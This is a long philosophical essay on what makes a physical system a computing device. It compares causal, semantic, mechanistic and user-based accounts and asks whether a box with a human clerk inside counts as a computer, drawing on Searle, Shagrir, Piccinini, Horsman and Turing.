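Campbell and Yang argue in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that every deterministic system computes some function. For the solar system, the input can be the planets' current positions, speeds and masses, and the output their positions and speeds a year later. If something rearranged the planets, they would still follow the laws of motion from their new positions, so the counterfactuals are also true. On this view Jupiter computes its orbit, whereas Cummins would say it only satisfies a function.

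Copeland hoped to avoid this result by requiring a computing system to have an architecture and an algorithm. One method of calculating orbits, for example, involves shifting the binary digits in a register one place to the right, and the solar system has no registers. Campbell and Yang argue that the solar system still counts as a computing system on his account, and that we should accept this. They want a notion of computing that a theory of the mind can use, not the everyday meaning of "computer", so they don't mind if computing turns out to be one way of describing causes and effects.

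The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to the view that everything computes. First, engineers have to work hard to build things that compute reliably, which is odd if everything already computes. Second, we can model a galaxy on a grid with cells of any size and time steps of any length, so the galaxy would apparently be performing all of the resulting computations at once. Defenders of the view usually reply that the interesting question is which computations a thing performs, since a rock and a laptop perform very different ones.

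That reply may be enough for a theory of the brain, but it is less helpful for deciding what a computing device is. If everything carries out computations, something else must distinguish a calculator from a rock. The mapping conditions are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether and how an object adds. Under those conditions, the gate box adds by columns, the look-up box adds without carrying, and the rock doesn't add.

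Anderson and Piccinini say their account rules out even the claim that everything computes something. To describe a computer chip in 0s and 1s, we already have to ignore much of its microscopic cause and effect. They think such a description is even less likely to mirror what goes on inside an ordinary object that nobody designed to compute.

### Systems without a manual

The adder box has numbers on its dials, but scientists also often describe unlabelled systems as computing, such as cells, brains, ant colonies and slime moulds. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) call these systems non-constructed computers. The designer of a constructed computer decides in advance what its physical states stand for, whereas a scientist studying a non-constructed computer has to find or impose a decoding.

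Their definition starts with an encoding φ, which gives each abstract state *y* its own group of physical states. No two groups overlap. Let *f* be what the physical system does between times *t* and *t*′, and *g* what the computation does. The system emulates the computation if, for every *y* and all such times,

*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*)).

In other words, if we start from any physical state that stands for *y* and let the physics run, we end up in a state that stands for whatever the computation turns *y* into. This has to hold for every *y*, including those that never occur, so the requirement is close to the counterfactual condition.

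The definition requires a physical system to match the intermediate states of a computation. Mathematicians have designed flows of an idealised fluid in which a particle drifts into a certain region if and only if a particular Turing machine eventually halts. Wolpert and Korbel don't count this as emulation, because the flow shows whether the machine halts but doesn't match the states it goes through.

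They also look for the set of all computations that a system emulates, rather than just one, and this set is often infinite. For example, if a system can emulate a universal Turing machine, we can read it as any Turing machine by considering only the starting states that contain that machine's program.

This makes it important to limit how much the encoding and decoding can compute. If the encoding had already added 3 and 2, the box would only have to keep the 5 unchanged. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting both to polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This prevents anyone from hiding a very difficult computation in the decoding.

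But addition and Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors are easy enough that an interpreter could do all the work of the adder box, or of the box in the desert, and stay well within the limit. A stricter rule, that the interpreter must translate each dial and each lamp separately, would suit the adder box better, because someone who never sees both numbers together can't add them.

With a natural system, we would first have to decide which parts correspond to the dials and lamps. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that a system implements a computation only relative to some labelling scheme, but argues that there can be good reasons for choosing one scheme over another. The numbers on the adder box's dials are one such reason. A slime mould has no numbers on it, so a biologist who wants to say what it computes needs a different reason for choosing a scheme.

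## Does computing require a purpose, a meaning or a user?

Even when a device passes the tests that the rock fails, we can sometimes read it as computing more than one function. The cat's gate was an AND gate or an OR gate depending on how we labelled the mice, but that choice only swaps two names. Shagrir describes a device for which the choice also affects which physical states count as the same.

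### Two gates in one device

The device has two input wires and one output wire. Each carries a low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| First input | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | medium | medium |
| Medium | medium | medium | medium |
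| High | medium | medium | high |

To treat this as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1. If only high voltages do, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If medium voltages count as 1 too, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. For example, one high input and one low input might produce a medium output of 5 volts, which counts as 0 under the first choice and 1 under the second.

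Both readings group neighbouring voltages together, as engineers do, and both hold for inputs that nobody has tried, so neither needs the kind of mapping that turned Putnam's rock into an automaton. The choice of reading is also limited. If we use the same code on every wire, we can't read the device as a gate whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Shagrir describes a second device that is such a gate if only high voltages count as 1, and an OR gate if medium ones count too. In the adder box, one gate compares the two 1-wires and another produces the carry. If we built those two gates from Shagrir's devices, the box would add correctly when only high voltages count as 1. When medium ones count too, both would be OR gates, and the box would add 1 and 1 to get 3.

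So something has to settle which function the device computes, if anything does. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed observers, meanings, purposes and users.

### Searle's wall

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address from 1990, argues that something computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

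Searle concedes that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the program's states to cause one another. His main argument rests on what he calls the "really deep problem," that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. A computer contains voltages, which count as 0s and 1s only because people treat them that way. Searle compares this to chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they wouldn't be serving as chairs unless someone used them or regarded them as chairs.

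Shagrir's device supports this argument better than the wall does. It meets the tighter conditions, and we still couldn't tell from a complete physical description whether 5 volts is a 0 or a 1.

Piccinini objects that engineers use evidence to find out which computations a machine performs, and that psychologists and neuroscientists do the same for brains. He concludes that if Searle's assumptions imply that this evidence makes no difference, the assumptions are wrong. Searle could answer that the evidence reveals patterns, which he agrees are real, and that calling a pattern a computation adds an interpretation.

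Searle may be right that computing depends on observers, but they can choose only among the interpretations that an object's physical properties allow, and these are more limited than his wall example suggests. A hiker can use a flat rock as a chair, but not a puddle. Similarly, nobody has used a wall as a word processor.

### No computation without representation

According to the semantic account, meaning makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums it up in a slogan from Jerry Fodor, "no computation without representation". Shagrir's version has three conditions:

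1. The system implements some formal structure, such as an arrangement of gates.
2. Some of its physical states represent something, such as numbers or objects nearby.
3. The relation between its inputs and outputs mirrors a relation between the things they represent.

When the dials on the adder box are set to 3 and 2, the lamps show 5, which is the sum of 3 and 2. A stomach also turns inputs into outputs, but its contents don't represent anything.

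Shagrir's main argument starts from the device with three voltages. It implements both an AND gate and an OR gate, and we might count it as one or the other depending on the setting, so something beyond implementation must determine which it counts as. He thinks what the voltages represent determines this. Suppose the device helps to sort fruit, with low output for apples and medium or high output for oranges. To explain how it sorts, we have to group medium with high, so the device is an OR gate. In a setting where medium meant the same as low, it would be an AND gate, even though nothing inside it had changed.

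On this view, meaning matters because it determines which physical states are grouped together. This doesn't imply that every change of meaning changes the computation. If the same outputs stood for lemons and limes, the device would still be an OR gate.

The semantic account must limit how a device handles its representations, because painting a picture and recording a speech also involve representations without being computations. Maley proposes that a computing device must manipulate the property that does the representing. If voltages represent a number, changing the voltages can be part of a computation, but painting the circuit red can't. The change must also be of the right kind. Erasing the top half of the numeral 86 on a blackboard isn't arithmetic, even though it leaves something like 00.

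The most familiar objection is that computer science doesn't seem to require meanings. Students often design a machine that checks whether a string consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. It accepts aabb and rejects aab, and the letters don't stand for anything. Maley replies that the mathematical theory covers more than computers, since light switches and deadbolt locks also implement simple automata, and that we reserve the word "computer" for things that handle representations.

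That is reasonable for light switches, but it would be strange to say that a laptop stops computing when a student runs this exercise on it. A better reply might be that the laptop's answer represents a fact about the string. But if that is enough, almost anything that answers a question will meet the requirement.

A second objection is that many philosophers hope to explain how thoughts get their meaning by describing the brain as a computer, which would be circular if computing already required meaning. Shagrir replies that such a theory must also explain the meaning of the brain's computational states without appealing to computation. This avoids the circle, but it means that computation alone explains less than some philosophers had hoped.

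### Numbers without apples

Frances Egan accepts that computing devices have contents, but thinks the relevant ones are mathematical. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she says that a system computes addition if we can map its physical states to numbers so that states paired with *n* and *m* cause a state paired with *n* + *m*. This takes two mappings. The realization function groups physical states into symbols. In the adder box, for example, it groups every brightness of a lit lamp under the symbol 1. The interpretation function then pairs the symbols with numbers, such as 101 with the number 5.

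Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, applies this to the brain. Egan's Brains Blog precis of the book gives the example of a mechanism in early vision that takes in light intensities and outputs the rate at which they change across the image. Scientists may say that the output represents an edge, but Egan calls this a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to what we ordinarily mean by seeing. In a frog, the state that triggers the tongue correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and which of these we say it represents depends on what we want to explain. Egan treats mathematical contents similarly, and sees little point in asking whether a brain state "really" represents a particular vector. We attribute such contents because they compactly describe how the states cause one another.

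An advantage of this view is that the same mathematics can describe mechanisms with very different jobs. To explain why a calculation is useful to an animal, Egan adds facts about the animal's surroundings, such as which internal states correspond to which objects. She thinks these facts and the mathematics are enough to explain how the animal succeeds. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience (2025)* argues instead that in some areas of brain science, what a state represents is a real part of the explanation.

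Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that something still has to determine the mathematics. He connects the same gate to two touch sensors and an arm in two set-ups. In the first, touching a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the second, touch produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched. We would explain the arm's movements by calling the gate an OR gate in the first set-up and an AND gate in the second. Shagrir concludes that the gate's mathematical content depends on what its voltages represent, which is pressure in one case and the absence of pressure in the other.

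Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the two set-ups differ in their causes and effects, and that we can describe those without deciding what represents what. She seems right that a wiring diagram would predict every movement of both arms. But we could make those predictions without the words AND and OR. To choose between the words, we have to count touch as 1 and no touch as 0, and the wiring doesn't require that. That choice is natural because we are interested in what happens when something touches the arm.

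### What the parts are for

Piccinini's mechanistic account requires a computing device to have a purpose, but not a meaning. He defines a mechanism as a system of organised parts that have purposes, as the heart has the purpose of pumping blood. A computing mechanism's purpose is to process states or signals, called vehicles, according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicles, not on what they are made of. In a digital computer, for example, the vehicles are strings of digits, which can be voltages or the positions of cogs.

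The account excludes a rock because the rock's parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do, but the stomach has to break down actual food, so its work is not medium-independent. The same seems to be true of a sieve, which has to separate actual pebbles. A machine for alphabetizing strings qualifies as a computing device even if the strings mean nothing, because it can still get the order right or wrong.

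The best reason to include purposes in an account of computing is that devices can compute incorrectly. If the carry wire in the box of gates breaks, the lamps show 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. On a purely causal account, the box is now correctly computing a different function, one that pairs 1 and 1 with 0. Piccinini says that a device miscomputes if it is computing a function *f* on an input *i* and its output is something other than *f*(*i*). Engineers put much of their effort into preventing this, and that effort makes sense only if there is something the box is supposed to do.

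Purposes are less obviously helpful with Shagrir's device. Piccinini explains that the grouping of voltages in an ordinary computer is not arbitrary, because its memory cells settle only into states that count as digits. The cells pass through the voltages in between, but the circuit's timing keeps those voltages from affecting the result. Shagrir's device, however, can settle in any of its three voltage ranges.

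Piccinini proposes looking at what the device is connected to. If its output drives an arm that moves only when the voltage is high, we should group low with medium, and the device is an AND gate. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little when the voltage is medium, and then we need to know whether a little movement counts. Looking beyond the arm may not help, since the full movement might reach large apples and the smaller one small apples. The arm's purpose might settle this. If someone built it to pick only large apples, the small movement is a failure to pick anything. But Shagrir could reply that we are now relying on what the signal means to the arm's owner.

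Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who also favour a mechanistic account, say that the device is a three-valued gate and that AND and OR are descriptions we add afterwards. Shagrir objects that an adder with a third stable voltage would then never perform the same computation as an ordinary adder, even if people used both for the same sums. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because the device with three voltages can do more. Dewhurst, who ties computation more closely to physical details such as voltages, admits that his view may imply that no two devices ever perform the same computation. That would be a serious drawback, since computation is useful largely because different machines can perform the same one.

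Piccinini leaves it to biologists and engineers to say what a part is for, and takes no side among philosophical theories of where purposes come from. This works well for hearts and calculators. But if extraterrestrials built the box in the desert as a toy, it acquired the purpose of finding greatest common divisors only when the finder started to rely on its answers. It would then have become a computing device without any change inside it, as under the input-output definitions.

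### Encoding and decoding

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, accept that consequence and make the user part of the definition. On their view, a physical system computes when someone or something uses it to find the result of an abstract calculation. Their example is a machine that adds 01 and 10, which are 1 and 2 in binary:

1. The user starts with an abstract problem, 01 + 10.
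2. The user encodes it by setting the voltages in two parts of the machine, with high for 1 and low for 0.
3. The machine's circuits change the voltages until they reach a final state.
4. The user decodes that state, high and high, as 11.

The user could also have worked out the answer on paper. If the machine works correctly, both methods give 11, and once people trust it to give the right answer, they no longer need to use paper.

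Horsman and colleagues developed this picture by comparing computing with experimental physics. To test a theory, physicists calculate what an object should do and compare that with what it does. Engineers do the same when they check a new chip against sums they have already worked out. On this view, a prototype that gives the right answers during its first tests is part of an experiment, and people can compute with it only when they have reason to rely on answers they haven't checked.

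A physical system must therefore meet four requirements to act as a computer:

1. There is a theory of how the device behaves, and people have tested it enough to be confident in it.
2. There is a way of representing the problem in the device's initial state and reading the answer from its final state.
3. The device has at least one basic physical operation that takes input states to output states.
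4. Theory, representation and operations fit together so that the physical route and the abstract route lead to the same answer.

The second requirement means that something has to do the encoding and decoding. Horsman and colleagues call it a computational entity. They argue that without one, a computation would be no different from any other physical process, and everything would compute.

Horsman and colleagues argue that requiring a user doesn't make computing as subjective as Searle says it is, because whether a device has a user is an ordinary fact. Someone who watches a student with a calculator can find out whether the student is entering problems and reading off answers, and two observers who disagree can look for more evidence. Whether a shop has customers also depends on people without being a matter of opinion.

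The user doesn't have to be human or conscious, because the definition only requires it to encode and decode. Engineers already describe terminals and light detectors as senders and receivers of messages. An AI program could likewise use a pocket calculator for sums it didn't work out internally, and the calculator would be computing for it.

However, the user must be able to do the encoding. If a cat walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving a differential equation, the cat would not be using the computer to solve the equation. Some cases may be hard to settle. Biologists argued for years before accepting in the 1960s that a honeybee's "waggle dance" passes information to other bees, but Horsman and colleagues point out that they were arguing about a fact.

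### An empty room, a brain and a wrong sum

Suppose a student types a long calculation into a calculator and leaves for good, and the calculator finishes it in an empty room. The table compares this case with a brain and with a calculator that shows 6 for 3 + 2.

| | Empty room | Brain | Wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Computes only relative to people who treat it as a calculator | Doesn't compute in itself | Wrong only relative to people's interpretation |
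| Semantic account | Computes if its states still have meanings | Computes if its states represent things in the right way | A false answer, or the right answer for another function |
| Mechanistic account | Computes | Computes if processing vehicles by a rule is one of its purposes | A miscomputation |
| Horsman and colleagues | Doesn't compute if nobody reads the answer | Computes if something encodes and decodes | Fails the fourth requirement |

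On most of these accounts, the student's departure changes little. The calculator keeps the meanings and purposes its designers gave it, just as a chair is still a chair when nobody is sitting on it. The exception is Horsman and colleagues, who compare the unused calculator to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them, when they were only potentially a communication.

On this view, whether the calculator was computing overnight depends on whether the student comes back the next morning and reads the answer. That is strange, because the calculator does exactly the same things overnight either way. Defenders of the view could say that "computing" describes the whole cycle, just as "delivering a letter" describes a trip that has to end at the right address. But we also need a word for what the calculator does before anyone reads the answer, and most people would call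 that computing.

Searle asks of the brain, "And who is the user?" The psychologist David Marr described vision as a process that turns a flat image into a description of objects in space. Searle objects that a description needs a reader, and that there is nobody in the head to read it. Daniel Dennett had suggested dividing the reader's job among simpler and simpler parts, until the simplest only switch between 0 and 1. Searle answers that even those need someone to treat their states as 0 and 1. In his view, the visual system doesn't compute an object's shape, just as a nail doesn't compute how far to go into a board. He makes an exception for a person who consciously works through a sum, because the rules guide what that person does.

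Maley's example of a moth suggests that a signal can have a use without having a reader. A moth's ear sends nerve impulses more often as a bat's calls get louder. When the rate is low, the moth steers away from the sound, and when it is high, the moth flies erratically or folds its wings. The rate stands for how close the bat is, and the moth's nervous system uses it to control the wings. Nothing in a nail does this. If Maley is right, the moth meets the semantic account's requirement, and it would be natural to say that its nervous system has the purpose of processing such signals. Horsman and colleagues' framework might also apply, with the ear encoding and the wing circuits decoding, but it is less clear what abstract problem the moth is trying to solve.

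The mechanistic account most easily explains the faulty calculator's wrong sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that on a semantic account, as on a causal one, the calculator is computing a different function. That seems too harsh on the semantic account, because if the keys mean 3 and 2 and the display means 6, the answer is false. But a false answer is not the same as a miscomputation. Someone who wants 3 + 2 and accidentally presses 3 + 3 will get the wrong answer from a calculator that has computed correctly.

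Horsman and colleagues' account has a different difficulty. If the physical and abstract routes disagree, the fourth requirement fails, so strictly the calculator was not acting as a computer for that sum. They describe a similar failure in physics, when the OPERA experiment reported faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011 because of a badly connected cable. The physicists were relying on a false theory of their equipment, as is anyone who trusts the faulty calculator. This explains why the user goes wrong. But an engineer who repairs the calculator would say that it was computing, but incorrectly, and the four requirements rule out that description.

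## Does a person inside stop the box from being a computing device?

We can turn many people's hesitation over calling the clerk's box a computing device into an argument against the definitions that consider only inputs and outputs:

1. If input-output behaviour alone decides whether a box is a computing device, then two boxes with the same behaviour are either both computing devices or both not.
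2. A box with a person in it can have the same input-output behaviour as a box of gates.
3. The box of gates is a computing device, but the box with a person in it isn't.
4. Therefore, input-output behaviour alone doesn't decide whether a box is a computing device.

The conclusion follows from the other three statements, and the first only spells out what "alone" means. To keep the input-output definitions, someone must deny either that the boxes behave alike or that the person makes a difference. Someone who is sure that only results matter can reverse the argument and conclude that the box with a person in it is a computing device. So the third statement needs a better reason than a feeling of hesitation. It would help to know what about a person makes us hesitate.

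### Rote, judgement and refusal

The clerk follows the page of rules by rote. The rules mention only crosses, circles and pebbles, and they always determine what to do next. If this is all the person does, it is hard to see why a person should make a difference, since Turing modelled his machine on this kind of work.

Other jobs take judgement. Suppose we replace the dials with a slot, and visitors push in slips of paper with their two numbers written by hand. Some people's 2s look like 3s, so whoever is inside has to decide what the visitor meant before adding. A person can do this without being able to state a rule for it. The person in the fourth box understands numbers, but adding 3 and 2 takes hardly any judgement, because everyone who can add gives the same answer.

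A person can also refuse to do the job, whereas a gate can break but can't refuse. The clerk might walk out, demand more money, or deliberately light the lamps for the wrong number. This freedom has little to do with how much judgement the job takes. A loyal clerk could spend years deciphering bad handwriting without cheating, while a bored one could follow the simplest rules for hours and then start making up the answers.

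### A machine with an oracle

Turing himself described a machine that relies on something other than rules for some of its steps. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) considers statements of the form "for every whole number *x* there is a whole number *y* such that...", where a machine can check any particular *x* and *y*. One example is the statement that, however far we count, there is always a further pair of prime numbers that differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Turing supposes that we have some unspecified way of telling which of these statements are true, "a kind of oracle as it were". A machine with an oracle works like this:

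1. The machine follows a table of rules, like any Turing machine, until it reaches a special setting called *o*. By then it has written one of these statements on its tape.
2. The table has no entry for *o*, so the rules don't determine what happens next. The oracle decides whether the statement is true.
3. If it is true, the machine goes into one setting, and if not, into another. The table has entries for both, so the machine carries on by its rules.

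Turing says only that the oracle "cannot be a machine". This follows from his 1936 proof that no Turing machine can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. The statement that a particular machine will do so has the form the oracle decides, because it means that for every number *x* there is a number *y* such that the machine has printed at least *x* digits after *y* steps. A machine that could do the oracle's job could therefore tell whether each Turing machine will go on printing digits for ever, which the 1936 proof rules out.

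A person in the box would be a very poor oracle. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* mentions an interpretation that connects the oracle with the intuition mathematicians use when they see that a statement is true although a given set of rules can't prove it. But nobody has shown that people can settle every statement of this form, and mathematicians have struggled with some of them for centuries.

How the oracle fits into the machine matters more here than what the oracle can do. The machine's rules have a gap, and something that doesn't follow those rules fills it. Calculemus calls oracle machines only partly mechanical, and compares them to Turing's "choice machines" of 1936, which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice. Turing called both of them machines, and he introduced the oracle machine as "a new kind of machine" one sentence after saying that the oracle itself can't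 be a machine. So in his usage, a device can be a machine even if it depends on something that isn't one.

### Counting the person's share

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, put an ordinary person where Turing had put the oracle. Their human-assisted Turing machine can ask a person certain kinds of question and, in the simplest version, gets each answer in a single step. They describe the difficulty of a task with a pair of quantities, one for the person's work and one for the machine's. Here is how the two grow for some of their examples:

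| Task | Person's work | Machine's work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading *n* printed characters | Stays the same, however long the text | Grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* |
| Conversation of *n* sentences, with a person who remembers it | Grows like *n* | Grows like *n* |
| The same, but the machine must resend everything so far each time | Grows like *n* | Grows like *n*² |
| The same, counting the time the person takes to read it | Grows like *n*² | Grows like *n*² |

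The person has little to do in the first task because they need to identify each letter of a typeface only once, and the machine can do the matching after that. The squares in the last two rows come from resending earlier sentences. In a conversation of 20 sentences, a machine that resends everything each time sends 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 20 = 210 sentences instead of 20.

We can count what the person and the gates each do in the box with the slips of paper in the same way. Suppose the person only reads the two numbers and sets the dials. The person then answers two questions per sum, and the gates do all the adding. Post offices have sorted mail in a similar way. A machine reads most of the addresses and sends pictures of the ones it can't read to a person, who types them in. In 2005 Amazon opened a service, named after the chess-playing Turk, that lets any program send questions to people and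 collect their answers.

It would be odd to say that a mail-sorting machine stops being a computing device whenever it can't read an address, or that it becomes one only when a program replaces the last human reader. Programs have taken over much of this work since 2007, so the table describes particular ways of dividing a task, not how much human help the task will always need.

Judgement causes a different problem when a question has no settled answer. Suppose a visitor pushes a joke through the slot, and a lamp lights if the joke is funny. Two sensible people might disagree without either being wrong, so we can't state a rule for when the lamp should light without mentioning the judge. The box therefore fails Piccinini's requirement of an independent rule. A program that judged jokes would fail it too, because the problem comes from the question and not from having a person in the box.

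### Paper machines

The most direct reply to the argument is that the box with the clerk in it *is* a computing device. Turing would probably have agreed. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he called the combination of a person and written instructions a "paper machine", and wrote that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps strictly to the instructions is in effect a universal machine.

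The same report describes an experiment in which a weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either another weak player or someone working a paper machine that plays chess. Turing, who had tried something like this, thought the player might find it quite hard to tell which. Schlumberger, hidden inside the Turk, chose its moves himself, whereas the operator of the paper machine only works out which move the rules require.

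Searle takes for granted that a person can be a computer. "A computer, me for example," he writes, could run the steps of a program. In his view, the clerk has a better claim than the gates to be following rules, because the clerk follows them consciously. An electronic computer "is not literally following any rules at all", although its designers have made it behave as if it were. Anyone who accepts this should find it strange to doubt that a box with a clerk inside is a computing device while accepting that a box of gates is one.

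Horsman and colleagues require a computation to have a user who encodes the problem and decodes the answer, but they warn against assuming that any person in the system is that user. The human computers of the past did small repetitive tasks without access to the encoding or decoding, so they were parts of the computer, and the scientists who set the problems were its users. Horsman and colleagues say the same about people who play online games that improve circuits for quantum computers or help sequence the genes of ash trees. They add that an AI program could set the problems, in which case the program would be the user and the human players would be parts of its computer.

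Computer scientists call this kind of work "human computation". *Computer Scientists Pull a Tom Sawyer To Finish Grunt Work* (Gomes, 2007), in the Wall Street Journal, called the name "oxymoronic", which shows that the older meaning of "computer" had disappeared. People who study such systems use the name literally. *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) offers a way to measure how much human processing power an algorithm uses, and applies it to several well-known systems.

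Maley appears to disagree, saying that someone who moves *a*s and *b*s around by a well-defined rule isn't computing anything if the letters are meaningless. But the clerk's crosses and circles are binary digits, so they have meaning, and Maley doesn't require the clerk to know that. On this view, a trainee who practised with a shuffled pack of cards that no dial had produced might not be computing, even while making the same movements as the clerk.

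Another reason to count the clerk's box as a computing device is that we can turn the box of seven gates into something close to it in small steps. Suppose we replace the first gate with a person who watches two bulbs and presses a switch if exactly one of them is lit. Surely the box still computes, since the person does what the first gate did and the other six gates work as before. We then replace the other gates in the same way, one at a time, until there are seven people and no gates. If one person then takes over all seven jobs, that person is doing something close to what the clerk does with the page of rules.

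Step-by-step arguments like this can go wrong. Pulling out all of a person's hair makes them bald, even though no single hair makes the difference. But with hair, we know what is being lost and why it matters. Here the box is losing gates, which are not essential if computation can take place in different materials. Someone who thinks the box stopped computing along the way needs to say what else it lost.

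### "Without human intervention"

One argument is that the box is no longer a computing device because it is no longer automatic. The best-known source for this requirement is *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, in which von Neumann (1945) ruled out further human intervention for a new electronic computer. If this rule applies to every computing device, the clerk's box does not seem to qualify.

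But von Neumann was defining an "automatic computing system", and he used "computing device" more broadly. Later in the report he described existing computing devices as "fully or partially automatic". He included desk computing machines among them, although a person had to enter the numbers and start each operation. He admitted that even an automatic device would generally need intelligent human help when something went wrong, though he hoped it might detect the most common faults itself, show where they were, and stop.

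Everyday language treats other machines in the same way. For decades, many lifts had an attendant inside who worked the controls. People still called them lifts, and called the ones without attendants automatic. Medieval cranes were lifting devices too, even though men raised the load by walking inside a large wheel.

It is also unclear whether the clerk *intervenes*. An engineer who reaches into a machine to free a jammed wheel intervenes, because the machine was supposed to run without the engineer. But the clerk's work is how the box is supposed to operate. A supervisor who opened the door to correct the clerk's mistake would be intervening.

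Rapaport includes "automatic" in a list of features that people usually associate with computers, meaning that no human intervenes except perhaps to write the program. Supplying the input or reading the output hardly counts as intervention. The list seems to describe typical modern computers rather than set conditions that every computing device must meet. It also includes being general-purpose, and the box of gates can only add. Rapaport also treats slide rules as clear cases of analog computers, even though a person has to operate them by hand.

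American courts have used human intervention as a test for another automatic device, the autodialler. A 1991 law restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", and courts often asked whether a system needed a person's help to make its calls. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) describes a text-messaging service with all the signs of human intervention that courts had relied on: the customer uploads a list of numbers, drafts the message, schedules it and activates it. In April 2021, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Supreme Court unanimously adopted a test based on what the equipment can do instead of how much a person does. SCOTUSblog's *Facebook Inc. v. Duguid* explains that an autodialler must be able to store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator. Duguid had proposed a broader definition,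 and argued that it would not cover ordinary mobile phones because they require human intervention. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the Court replied that all devices require some, and declined to take on a "difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much". The narrow definition still holds, and TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* reported in August 2026 that very few autodialler suits get past the early stages.

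The Court's difficulty would arise for computing devices too. A person turns the dials of the adder box, reads the lamps and replaces the fuses, and a person designed the gates. To count the clerk's work as intervention but none of this, we would already need a reason to treat the clerk's work differently. "Automatic" is still a useful word, because someone who orders an adding machine and gets a box with a clerk inside can fairly complain about having to pay the clerk's wages, even if the box is a computing device.

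### "Men born in the usual manner"

Turing also wanted to exclude people, or "men born in the usual manner", when he defined "machine" in 1950 to ask whether machines can think. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique, as well as machines whose builders couldn't explain how they worked because they had designed them largely by experiment.

Turing found it hard to satisfy all three wishes. Without some restriction, two engineers who had a baby might claim to have made a thinking machine. He suggested that the engineers should all be of one sex, but he thought it was probably possible to grow a complete human being from a single skin cell. This would be a remarkable feat of biology, but we would still not want to call it constructing a thinking machine. So he gave up the first wish and allowed only digital computers into his test.

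This exclusion gives little support to the argument from the hidden person. Turing was asking whether machines can think, and if people had counted as machines, the answer would have been an immediate yes. The question about computing doesn't need this protection, since everyone agrees that people can do sums. The conditions Turing considered also concern how something came into existence, so they would exclude a clerk from the contest for having been born, whatever the clerk does. Strictly, they would exclude only the clerk and not the box, which somebody built.

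Even the restriction to digital computers keeps a connection to people, because Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with human computers. He noticed that this comparison would be nearly circular as a definition, so he described the machine's parts instead: a store for information, an executive unit that carries out individual operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the right order.

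The clerk's box has something corresponding to each part. The cards, the pebble and the page of rules are the store. The clerk acts as the executive unit by carrying out each rule, and as the control by keeping track of which comes next. The main difference is in the control. A machine's control is built so that it necessarily follows the rules, while a person who lacks the authority to deviate from them, like Turing's human computer, can still do so.

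### Tired clerks and wrong sums

This suggests a different reply to the argument, that the two boxes don't behave alike. A real clerk would be more likely than the gates to get the ten-thousandth sum of the day wrong. Turing thought a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. In a 1951 remark that Rapaport quotes, he added that mathematicians can't avoid mistakes, because the danger comes with their power of sometimes finding an entirely new method.

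The argument needs only one possible pair of boxes that behave alike. If the boxes behave differently, an input-output definition can classify them differently, and the argument fails. Even if the clerk can't be made more reliable, an engineer could add a circuit to the other box that spoils sums as often as the clerk does. That box would then add badly, but it would still be a computing device.

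Turing seems to have had this kind of imitation in mind. In a sample conversation from the 1950 paper, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the witness answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. The witness may be a person who forgot to carry a digit, or a machine imitating one.

A box's input-output behaviour consists of what it would do for each input. A clerk who is free to cheat, but would in fact give the right answer every time, therefore has the same input-output behaviour as a perfect set of gates, even if only the clerk could do otherwise. A bribe through the slot might change the clerk's answers, but a bribe isn't a setting of the dials. A strong magnet might also change the gates' answers, and we don't disqualify the gates for that.

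Unpredictability doesn't distinguish people from computers either. Turing mentions computers with a random element, whose instructions can include throwing a die. He says that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase. He adds that we can't normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element, because one that bases its choices on the digits of π would look much the same.

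The clerk's freedom matters more when we want to know which procedure produced an answer. In 1952 Turing played chess against a colleague, Alick Glennie, by working through the rules of a chess program on paper. When programmers ran those rules on a computer much later, it didn't always choose the recorded moves, possibly because Turing had skipped the calculation for moves that looked bad to him. If so, his moves came partly from the program and partly from his own judgment.

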